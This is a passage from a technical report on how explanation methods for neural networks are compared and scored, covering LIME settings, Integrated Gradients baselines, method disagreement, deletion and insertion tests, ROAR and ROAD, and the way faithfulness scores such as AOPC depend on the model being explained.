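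Some settings matter for a single explanation but hardly affect a benchmark. LIME's map of an image changes with the random seed, but if these changes are independent between images, averaging over 1,735 images shrinks their effect by a factor of about 42. LIME also divides each image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and their number can shift the scores of many images in the same direction. The insertion score measures how fast the class score recovers when the most important pixels are restored first. Bansal and colleagues found that changing the number of superpixels moved the average insertion score about 130 times as much as changing the seed. One seed is therefore enough for benchmarking LIME, but one arbitrary superpixel count is not, and someone relying on a single map should check both.

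The effect of a setting can also depend on the model. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small region that, when blurred, brings the class score close to zero, and it runs for 300 steps by default. On the adversarially trained networks the search settled after about 10 steps, while on the standard networks the maps kept changing. The number of steps can therefore change how different the two kinds of network appear.

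LRP's strong result in the same-layer comparison also depends on a setting. One common version has a parameter $\gamma$ that gives extra weight to positive contributions as it works back through the network. Rao and colleagues found poor localisation for values up to 0.01, especially at the input, and good localisation for larger values, including the customary 0.25. They attribute this to a large $\gamma$ suppressing negative contributions in the intermediate layers, so that the signs found at the final layer carry down to the pixels. If so, LRP at the input localises well partly because it inherits the final layer's map, and the layer confound returns in another form.

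Settings that work on photographs may not carry over to other data. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) explained a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. They kept the same basic method but varied the size and shape of the hidden regions and what replaced them, and some of the resulting maps contradicted each other. Replacement values can have a physical meaning in radar data. Calm water usually looks dark, so filling a patch with the lowest value may add apparent water instead of removing evidence. Schlegel and Hänsch also describe 2025 work by Pihlgren and Främling, who varied each stage of a RISE-like procedure and found that how the image was divided and sampled could affect the explanations more than the formula that turned the outputs into attributions.

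### A pixel that equals the baseline

Integrated Gradients has a setting that can make an important pixel vanish from the map. Take an invented killer whale detector that looks at two pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The pixel $x_1$ lies on the whale's black back and $x_2$ on its white eye patch:

$$f(x) = 2(1 - x_1) + x_2$$

For a real whale, $x = (0, 1)$ and the score is 3. Painting the back white would lower it to 1, so the model clearly uses $x_1$. The attributions for this image are:

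| Baseline | Baseline's own score | Back, $x_1$ | Eye patch, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Furthest from the image (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With a black baseline, the back gets zero attribution because the formula multiplies by $x_1 - x'_1 = 0$. The attributions still add up correctly because a black image already scores 2 points for having a dark back, which leaves only the 1 point from the eye patch to explain.

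*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. If a patient's blood sugar and the baseline are both 0, blood sugar gets no credit for a prediction of high risk, although a reading of 0 would be fatal.

They consider several alternatives, each with a drawback. The image furthest from the input avoids the blind spot but contains a lot of information about the input, so it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy assigns little importance to smooth areas, since blurring barely changes them. A random image can match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many baselines, such as photographs from the training data, reduces this problem but needs more computation to give stable results. They do not name a best baseline, and they note that it is unclear how to compare baselines fairly when some need many more samples than others.

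Two studies could also both report a baseline of zeros but use different images, depending on their software. Many image networks receive pixels after the software has subtracted the average colour. Zeros then represent a greyish image, and negative numbers represent black.

### How much disagreement is about the model?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, named the conflict between explanations of the same prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often run into it. Most of them meant that the methods picked different top features, or gave those features different signs or a different order. Of the 25, 24 thought raw attribution values were not comparable between methods. They turned these criteria into measures, such as feature agreement, the fraction of the top $k$ features that two explanations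 share.

These measures can show disagreement between two maps that are both correct. For the linear model at the start of this report, the slopes were $(3, -2, 1)$ and the contributions from a zero baseline were $(3, -4, 5)$. The top two features are $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the first map and $x_3$ and $x_2$ in the second, so feature agreement is only one half.

Even two SHAP maps can measure different things. Suppose a model computes $f(x) = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two features are always equal in the data and have mean zero. At $x = (1, 1)$, one version of SHAP replaces a missing feature with values drawn independently of the others, and gives $(1, 0)$. Another version infers the missing feature from those present, and gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ because $x_2$ predicts $x_1$ perfectly. The first map shows how the model uses each feature, and the second shows which features carry information about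 its output. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to unstated choices of this kind, including the baseline and the path, and ask authors to report them.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, investigated how much disagreement such choices produce. They generated tabular data from known formulas, trained small networks on it, and sorted the methods into four groups by what they measure. One group measures slopes, and the other three measure contributions relative to a fixed reference (such as zero), a chosen baseline, or the average prediction.

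The first test measured how closely a feature's attributions follow its true contribution from case to case. Integrated Gradients with an average baseline and the SHAP-like methods did very well, while the correlations for plain gradients were erratic and often near zero. The second test was to identify which 10 of 20 features mattered at all, and here plain gradients were almost perfect for linear effects. Both gradient results make sense for a linear effect. Its slope is the same in every case, so it cannot track a changing contribution, but it is zero only if the feature is irrelevant.

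Changing the baseline can leave such correlations perfect and still reverse a ranking. Let $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ averages 0 and $x_2$ averages 2. For a case with $x = (1, 2)$, a zero baseline gives attributions of $(1, 2)$ and an average baseline gives $(1, 0)$, so the top feature changes from $x_2$ to $x_1$. But the two attributions for $x_2$ differ by exactly 2 in every case, so their correlation is 1. Koenen and Wright found the same pattern in a dataset on reoffending, where most methods correlated highly on each feature but disagreed on rankings. They conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement.

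That conclusion is stronger than the simulation can support, because each feature contributes separately in all of its formulas. If $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, Integrated Gradients gives feature $i$ the value $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$, and the Shapley calculation gives the same value for the same baseline. Changing the baseline only adds a constant to each feature's values, so these methods are almost guaranteed to correlate highly once the network has learned the formula. When features interact, the methods can differ even with matching baselines, as they did for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they left out interactions and correlated features.

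The methods still disagreed somewhat in this favourable setting. Input×Gradient followed nonlinear effects much less accurately than Integrated Gradients after standardisation had set each feature's mean to zero. This is a weakness of Input×Gradient, since the slope at one point is a poor guide to the total effect of a curve. The study does not show what percentage of the disagreement each cause explains, but it shows that low rank agreement alone is weak evidence that any of the methods has failed.

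### Display and selection

The same attributions can also produce different heatmaps, depending on how they are plotted. Sturmfels and colleagues sum each pixel's attributions over the colour channels, take the absolute value, and cap the results at the 99th percentile. Suppose a map of 10,000 pixels has one value of 100, two hundred values of 10, and 1 everywhere else. Without a cap, a linear brightness scale shows one bright pixel on a nearly black background. The 99th percentile is 10, so with the cap that pixel looks only as bright as the two hundred pixels with a value of 10.

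Many programs also stretch each map to fill the colour scale, so a map whose largest attribution is 0.01 looks as intense as one whose largest is 10. Maps from the same method should share a scale if readers are meant to compare their strength. A shared scale would not fix the problem for maps from different methods, because their units may differ.

The choice of example heatmaps can matter more than their colours. A paper has room for only a few, and almost any method looks good on some images and bad on others. Rao and colleagues sort all of a method's maps by localisation score, divide them into six groups from the best 2% to the worst 2%, and show the average map of each group. For RISE on the grid images, this revealed clear maps for about half of the dataset and noisy ones for the rest. The averages are readable because the correct photograph is always in the same corner of the grid.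 In ordinary photographs, objects appear in different places, so averaging would blur the maps.

For tabular data, many tools summarise a dataset by the average absolute attribution of each feature. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) warn that the underlying methods were not designed to give a global view. A feature with an attribution of 0.1 in every case has the same average as one with an attribution of 10 in 1% of cases and zero elsewhere, but a user would probably want to know about the second feature's rare but large effect.

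### Are defaults the fairer comparison?

Comparing methods at their default settings shows practitioners what they are likely to get, since most run the software as it comes. Few move Integrated Gradients to the last layer or blur its maps, so testing it that way may seem artificial. Practitioners also have little else to guide their choice of method. When Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists conflicting explanations, the participants relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose in 86% of their answers.

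The objection is right about which tool to pick up, but a default comparison cannot say why one tool did better. If Grad-CAM wins at its usual layer, a developer might try to improve the gradient formula when changing the layer would have closed the gap. Different comparisons suit different questions:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Each method at its defaults | Which package works better as most people run it? |
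| Same layer, resolution and baseline | Does the formula itself make a difference? |
| Each method tuned with equal effort on separate data | Which method can do better on this task? |
| Each method over a range of plausible settings | Would the ranking survive another reasonable choice? |

Default settings vary between software libraries and versions, so even a comparison at defaults needs a full list of settings, including whether the method explains the logit or the probability. Testing a range of settings is the most useful addition to such a comparison, because it shows whether the best method depends on settings that nobody chose deliberately.

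## Does deleting pixels test the explanation or the model's reaction to damaged images?

Matching layers, baselines and settings makes a comparison of explanation methods fairer, but the test that scores the maps can still favour some methods over others. The most common faithfulness tests damage the image. If a map marks the pixels that matter, deleting them should lower the network's confidence in its prediction. But confidence can also fall because the network has never seen an image with holes in it, and the score does not separate these two causes.

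### Deletion and Insertion step by step

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the test its best-known form. Deletion works as follows:

1. Run the network on the intact image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the pixels with the highest attributions to zero, a fixed number at a time, and record the probability again.
3. Continue until no pixels are left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of deleted pixels and measure the area under the curve.

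With $K$ equal steps and recorded probabilities $p_0, \dots, p_K$, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{p_{i-1} + p_i}{2}$$

In deletion, a good map makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first, so a larger area is better.

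*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the network stops recognizing the bird. This is exact only if the predicted probability of "albatross" stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. A steady fall from 1 to 0 over the first 54% of the pixels gives the same area.

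Petsiuk and colleagues started Insertion from a blurred image because an oval group of pixels restored to a plain grey canvas could look like a balloon, and blurring reduces such false evidence. For Deletion, they preferred to replace pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. On ResNet-50, their method RISE beat Grad-CAM, with a deletion area of 0.108 against 0.123 (lower is better). RISE builds its maps by dimming pixels to zero, the same baseline the test uses to remove them.

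### The fill value can decide the winner

For the linear model from the start of this report, $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$ at $(1, 2, 5)$, the slopes and the contributions each won one version of the infidelity test. Deletion is just as sensitive to how the tester changes a feature. The slopes put the features in the order $x_1, x_3, x_2$, and the contributions from a zero baseline put them in the order $x_3, x_1, x_2$. Suppose one tester deletes a feature by setting it to zero and another by reducing it by 1:

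| Order of deletion | Outputs, set to zero | Area | Outputs, reduced by 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By slope | 4, 1, −4, 0 | −0.33 | 4, 1, 0, 2 | 1.33 |
| By contribution | 4, −1, −4, 0 | −1.00 | 4, 3, 0, 2 | 2.00 |

The contributions score best on the first test, and the slopes score best on the second. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for linear models in general. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion are optimal when removed features are filled with zeros, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when features are perturbed with uniform noise.

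Picard and colleagues found the same instability in deep networks. On a ResNet-50, the Deletion ranking of more than 15 methods changed considerably with the fill (such as noise, the average colour or shuffled pixels). The Insertion ranking was much more stable over 11 fills, but they don't consider this a strength. About 80% of the Insertion score comes from images that are far from the training data, judged by the network's internal features, while 80% of the Deletion score comes from images that still resemble it. Insertion therefore favours whichever map produces an image close to the training data in the fewest steps, which depends little on the fill.

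A good fill would remove information and still leave a familiar kind of image. None of the fills tested did both. Most weren't neutral, since the network confidently predicted a class for an image containing only the fill. Using a generative model to paint plausible content into the hole didn't resolve the trade-off either, and Sarpong and Commey add that such a model needs validating itself. Picard and colleagues propose computing a fill for each network by searching for an image that brings the features in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This improves the trade-off but gives every network a different fill.

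Researchers still use these scores as training targets, as in *Learn to Rank* (2026). *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve directly, but then examines the hidden computation behind the score. A high insertion score shows that the restored pixels are enough to produce the class along that sequence of images, but the network may process these partial images differently from the whole one.

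### Retraining after deletion

Much of the fall in accuracy after pixels are deleted can come from the model's unfamiliarity with damaged images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deleted 90% of the pixels of ImageNet photographs at random. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. But when they trained new networks on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing, accuracy was 63.53%. This shows that most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the original network could not use it.

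This led them to propose ROAR (remove and retrain). For each explanation method, they took the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels that the method ranked as most important and replaced them with the average colour, in both the training and the test images. They then trained five networks from scratch on each version and measured their accuracy. A large drop meant the method had found pixels that were hard to do without.

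Three of the most common methods, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, all seemed to work when the model wasn't retrained. With retraining, they did no better than deleting pixels at random or using an edge detector that ignores the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared attributions over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the attributions over those copies.

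Retraining removes the mismatch between training and test images, but each explanation method is then judged on different networks, not the one it explained. A new network can learn to use pixels that the original ignored. If two features carry the same information, deleting one doesn't lower accuracy after retraining, even if the original network relied on that one alone. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR as more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset.

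The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR illustrate the difference. They generated 16 features, only four of which contained the signal that determines the label, and added a shared source of noise to all 16. They then deleted the 12 uninformative features first, the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed high until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues count this in favour of ROAR. However, the best linear model for these data gives the 12 features non-zero weights, because they help it to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. The original model depended on them, so at least part of the fall without retraining correctly reflected that dependence. ROAR instead showed, also correctly, which features a new model would need.

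### When the hole reveals the class

Retraining also introduces a new source of error. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A perfect map marks the object, and deletion leaves a grey hole in its place. A retrained network can classify the picture by the position of the hole, so its accuracy doesn't drop and the perfect map gets a bad score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show how to separate this leak from the information in the remaining pixels. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the image after filling. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, and a vertical bar means that something else is already known. Then

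$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information leaked by the shape of the mask. The third offsets the second to the extent that the filled image hides the mask. A constant fill makes the holes obvious, so the third term is close to zero and offsets almost none of the leak.

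The leak is large. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks and no pixel values. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), hides the holes by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all of them together, and it adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the averages. They tested eight explanation methods by deleting the most important pixels first and then, separately, the least important first. The two tests ought to produce similar rankings:

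| Rank correlation between | Constant fill | Neighbour-average fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining no longer changed the rankings much, ROAD skips it and tests the original network, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The agreement between rankings with and without retraining is good evidence that filling deleted pixels with a constant value had distorted the earlier rankings. It doesn't show that the new rankings are right, because tests that share a bias can also agree.

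### Solid holes and scattered holes

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias. They deleted half the pixels in photographs of birds, either scattered at random or in one random rectangle. Neither pattern contained information about any network. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with scattered deletions but only 28% with a rectangle. A network can often work out a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it has much more trouble when a rectangle hides the bird's head.

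Maps that mark compact areas therefore have an advantage. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several methods, along with some controls, and repeated the tests on three datasets. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Even without blurring, a simple measure of mask fragmentation accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had similarly reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

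As with localisation scores, blurring raises the ROAR score without adding information about the network, so Song and colleagues conclude that a better score is not in itself evidence of a more informative map. The blurring results alone don't rule out the possibility that blurring may make a noisy map more accurate, just as smoothing a noisy measurement can bring it closer to the truth without adding data. The random rectangle is stronger evidence for their conclusion because it scores far better than random pixels, even though it contains no information that blurring could bring out.

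ROAD is still used as a safeguard. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD results for its new method alongside Deletion and Insertion because ROAD reduces leakage through the mask. The new method has the best overall ROAD score on all three classifiers in the study. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of fragmentation with such scores, so that readers can see whether smoother maps may explain the lead.

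### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, changed both the training and the deletion. Their in-domain single-deletion score works as follows:

1. Divide every image into a grid of 16 square patches.
2. Take a trained network and continue its training for 30 passes through the data, with one random patch set to zero in half of the images.
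3. For each test image, delete each of the 16 patches in turn and record how far the logit of the correct class falls.
4. Add up the map's attributions within each patch.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over all test images.

In symbols, for $N$ images and the rank correlation $r$,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A_{n,m}\big\rangle_{m=1}^{16},\ \big\langle f(x_n) - f(x_n^{(m)})\big\rangle_{m=1}^{16}\Big)$$

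where $A_{n,m}$ is the sum of the attributions in patch $m$ of image $n$, and $x_n^{(m)}$ is the image without that patch. Take a simpler case with four patches. If deleting them lowers the logit by 4, 2, 1 and −1, and their attribution sums are 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, the map has swapped the second and third places, and the correlation is 0.8.

The extra training makes images with one missing patch familiar to the network. Half of the training images were intact, which matches the proportion in the test, where each damaged image is compared with the intact one. The maps aren't used to choose what to delete, so every explanation method is tested on the same network and the same damaged images.

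The mask cannot leak the class either. The position of the missing patch is random and therefore independent of the class. Knowing the class leaves the uncertainty about the mask, $H(M)$, unchanged:

$$I(C;M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C) = H(M) - H(M) = 0$$

This would no longer hold if the patches followed the outlines of objects, because the shape of the hole could then identify the class.

### The ranking

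Hesse and colleagues evaluated 23 methods, counting variants separately. Nineteen ran on a ResNet-50, two work only on transformers, and two are networks that produce their own maps. The table compares three tests for some of the methods on the ResNet-50. Higher is better in each column, but only the order within a column is meaningful:

| Method | Ordinary deletion | Single patch, original network | Single patch, after extra training |
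|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.395 | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 |

Grad-CAM leads clearly on the original network but loses that lead after the extra training, which lowers its score by about 0.11 and hardly changes the score of Integrated Gradients with a random-noise baseline. Some of Grad-CAM's lead may therefore have come from the network's reaction to unfamiliar holes. The two single-patch rankings still have a correlation of 0.89, so most of the order is unchanged. SmoothGrad-Squared, one of the two methods that succeeded in ROAR, ranks near the bottom here.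 According to Hooker and colleagues, it tends to remove whole objects, and Song and colleagues found that ROAR favours this kind of hole.

Even the best method that works on any network scores only about 0.25 out of a possible 1, while BagNet-33 scores 0.797. BagNet-33 adds up evidence from small regions 33 pixels wide, so its output is close to a sum of separate contributions from different parts of the image. Deleting one patch mostly removes that patch's contribution, which the network's own map already shows. The higher score therefore reflects a different network as well as a different map. BagNet-33 is also less accurate than the ResNet-50 (68% against 77%).

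The ranking is stable when the details of the test change:

| Change | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Different seed for the extra training | At least 0.996 |
| 4 patches instead of 16 | 0.93 |
| 64 patches instead of 16 | 0.90 |
| Random noise as the fill instead of zeros | 0.99 |
| Blurred image as the fill instead of zeros | 0.96 |

The result for the fill contrasts with the instability that Picard and colleagues found in ordinary Deletion, probably because Hesse and colleagues repeated the extra training with each fill, so the network could learn to treat that fill as missing content. With 64 patches, most scores were between 0 and 0.06, too close together to separate the methods well. The networks used to check the effect of seeds seem to have shared pretrained weights. If so, the check covers random variation in the last stage of training but not variation between networks trained from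 scratch.

### Signed or absolute values?

Earlier studies had found that taking the absolute values of attributions improves deletion scores. Hesse and colleagues confirmed this for ordinary deletion, but in their own single-patch test, absolute values lowered the scores of the stronger methods. With a random-noise baseline, they raise the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.198 to 0.273 in ordinary deletion but lower it from 0.255 to 0.125 in the single-patch test. Input×Gradient, a weak method in both tests, scores better with absolute values in each.

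An invented example shows how both results can be right. A network gives a photograph with three patches, a boat, water and sky, a score of 3 for "boat". Deleting the boat lowers the score to 1, deleting the water raises it to 4, and deleting the sky changes nothing. A map of how much each deletion lowers the score gives the boat +2, the water −1 and the sky 0. But once the boat is gone, the water is the only evidence left for "boat", and deleting it lowers the score from 1 to 0.

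| Order of deletion | Scores |
|---|---|
| Signed, fixed map: boat, sky, water | 3, 1, 1, 0 |
| Absolute, fixed map: boat, water, sky | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| Signed, map updated after each step: boat, water, sky | 3, 1, 0, 0 |

In ordinary deletion, the tester computes the map once, on the intact image, and keeps using it after most of the image is gone. By then the water's negative sign is no longer correct, but its size still correctly shows that the water matters, so ranking by absolute value works better. If the tester recomputes the map after each deletion, the water's attribution changes to +1 and the signed ranking works just as well. In the single-patch test, the boat is always present when the water is deleted, so the signed map ranks the three effects perfectly, while the absolute map wrongly places the water above the sky.

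When Hesse and colleagues updated the maps in this way on ImageNet, the signed versions of Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients improved and became the best methods in the ordinary deletion test. They tentatively suggest that a value's sign is reliable close to the image that the map explains, and that its size matters more further away. If they are right, a preference for absolute values reflects how much of the image a test deletes more than how the network decides.

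### Single patches and a substitute network

The single-patch test can also mislead, because it misses redundancy between patches. If a network can recognise a face from either eye, and the eyes are in different patches, deleting one eye changes nothing, so the test treats both as unimportant. In the simplest model, $f(a, b) = \max(a, b)$ with $a = b = 1$, deleting either input leaves the output unchanged, but deleting both lowers it by 1. The Shapley calculation gives each input one half, and the test would penalise that attribution. Hesse and colleagues accept that real networks combine patches, and argue that every deletion test has to simplify the network somehow. The test also ignores where the attributions lie within a patch, which suits coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's.

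The other limit is that the scores describe the network after extra training, while the user may want to explain the original. This training changes the network much less than ROAR does, and all methods share the same new network. The ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images went from 76.1% to 76.9%. With the most damaging patch missing, its accuracy rose from 42% to 54%, as the training intended, so its behaviour on damaged images changed.

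Hesse and colleagues checked whether the two versions still decide in similar ways by comparing their probabilities for the correct class. The average difference was 0.049, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which has a different architecture. The Grad-CAM maps differed by 0.047 and 0.193 respectively. These results are reassuring, but VGG-16 is a lenient comparison. A stricter comparison would use a copy of the ResNet-50 with the same amount of extra training on intact images, to show how much of the difference comes from the missing patches.

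## Why can faithfulness scores mislead when the models differ?

The deletion tests described so far mostly compare explanation methods on a single network. Many studies use the same kind of score to compare networks, for example to argue that a new training procedure makes a model's explanations more faithful. This only works if equally good explanations get equal scores on different models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that they don't, even when the models only add four numbers.

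### Two perfect explanations with different scores

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) measures how far a model's output falls as a tester removes features one at a time. For an input $x$ with $N$ features and an order of removal $r$,

$$\text{AOPC}(f, x, r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(x) - f\big(x \text{ without } r_1, \dots, r_i\big)\Big]$$

In text, removing a word often means replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word. Two common faithfulness scores use this average:

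- Comprehensiveness removes the most important features first. A good explanation makes the output fall early, so higher is better.
- Sufficiency removes the least important features first. If the top features are enough for the prediction, the output stays high until they go, so lower is better.

Edin and colleagues apply both to two linear models with weights $(0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4)$ and $(0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2)$. All four inputs are 1, so each model outputs 1. Removing an input sets it to 0, so the weights are the true attributions.

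| Model and order of removal | Fall after each removal | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First model, most important first | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | Comprehensiveness 0.75 |
| Second model, most important first | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | Comprehensiveness 0.90 |
| First model, least important first | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | Sufficiency 0.50 |
| Second model, least important first | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | Sufficiency 0.35 |

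The second model looks better explained on both scores, but only because it puts most of its weight on one input. Even a wrong explanation of the second model can score higher than the perfect explanation of the first. If a map swaps the second model's top two features, the output falls by 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 as features are removed, and comprehensiveness is 0.775.

Agreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency is not extra evidence either. When a linear model's output falls from 1 to 0 over four removals, the two scores always add up to 1.25. Since lower sufficiency is better, any improvement in one score comes with an equal improvement in the other.

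How a model combines its features matters too. Edin and colleagues compare an OR model with an AND model:

$$f_{\text{OR}} = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_{\text{AND}} = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

The expression $x_1 \lor x_2$ is 1 if either input is 1, and $x_1 \land x_2$ is 1 only if both are. In the OR model, the first removal never lowers the output because the other input of the pair is still there. In the AND model, it always costs at least 0.3. Trying every order of removal gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any explanation could get:

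| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second linear model | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible explanation of the AND model therefore has a higher comprehensiveness than the best possible explanation of the OR model.

### The effect of confidence

A difference in confidence can also produce a difference in scores. Suppose two image classifiers rank the pixels identically, but model B's probability for the predicted class is half of model A's at every step. In a task with many classes, a probability of 0.4 can still be the highest. The area under the curve is an average of these probabilities, so the factor comes out of the sum:

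$$\text{AUC}_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\tfrac12 p_{i-1} + \tfrac12 p_i}{2} = \tfrac12\,\text{AUC}_A$$

The same happens to AOPC, since halving every probability halves every fall. Suppose model A's probabilities are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 during Deletion, and 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 during Insertion. For simplicity, Insertion starts from the same blank image that Deletion ends with.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Which model looks better? |
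|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.17 | B |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.23 | A |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.30 | A |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.23 | B |

The Deletion area and comprehensiveness use the same sequence of damaged images, but the Deletion area measures how low the probability gets, whereas comprehensiveness measures how far it falls from its starting point. Because a less confident model starts lower, the Deletion area favours it and comprehensiveness favours the more confident model.

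Real models rarely differ by a constant factor, but *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) reports the same split between Deletion and Insertion for adversarially trained networks. It recommends against using these scores to compare models whose confidence differs. Hesse and colleagues note that one earlier study tried to reduce the problem by testing only the 250 most confidently and correctly classified images, but they object that these images may not represent the rest.

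Language models show a similar pattern. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and scored LIME and KernelSHAP explanations on eight datasets. Their scores average over the top 10% to 50% of tokens (words or parts of words) instead of every removal. These are the LIME results for Llama-3 8B on two of the datasets:

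| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, full model | 0.332 | 0.237 | 0.139 |
| OpenBookQA, 16 layers removed | 0.220 | 0.111 | 0.068 |
| SST-2, full model | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.097 |
| SST-2, 16 layers removed | 0.491 | 0.238 | 0.248 |

On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, both scores fell by about half, as they do for model B, which is worse for comprehensiveness but better for sufficiency. On SST-2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, both scores more than doubled while accuracy fell to about chance. Tropeano and colleagues conclude that removing attention layers tends to make explanations less faithful, and acknowledge that lower confidence may be part of the reason. Without correcting for each model's range of scores, we can't use these results to separate a change in the explanations from a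 change in the model's outputs.

### Using the empty input as a yardstick

An earlier remedy compares each fall with the largest change one might expect, which is the difference between the model's outputs for the full input and an empty one. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) studied rationales, the words that people had marked as the reason for a label. They noticed that a classifier for personal attacks predicted "no attack" even for an empty comment, so by the usual measure, marking no words at all was a perfectly sufficient explanation of a "no attack" prediction.

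For comprehensiveness, their normalised score is

$$\frac{p(x) - p(x \text{ without the rationale})}{p(x) - p(\text{empty input})}$$

with values limited to between 0 and 1. They rescale sufficiency in the same way. After the correction, the rationales for "no attack" turned out to be barely more informative than an empty text.

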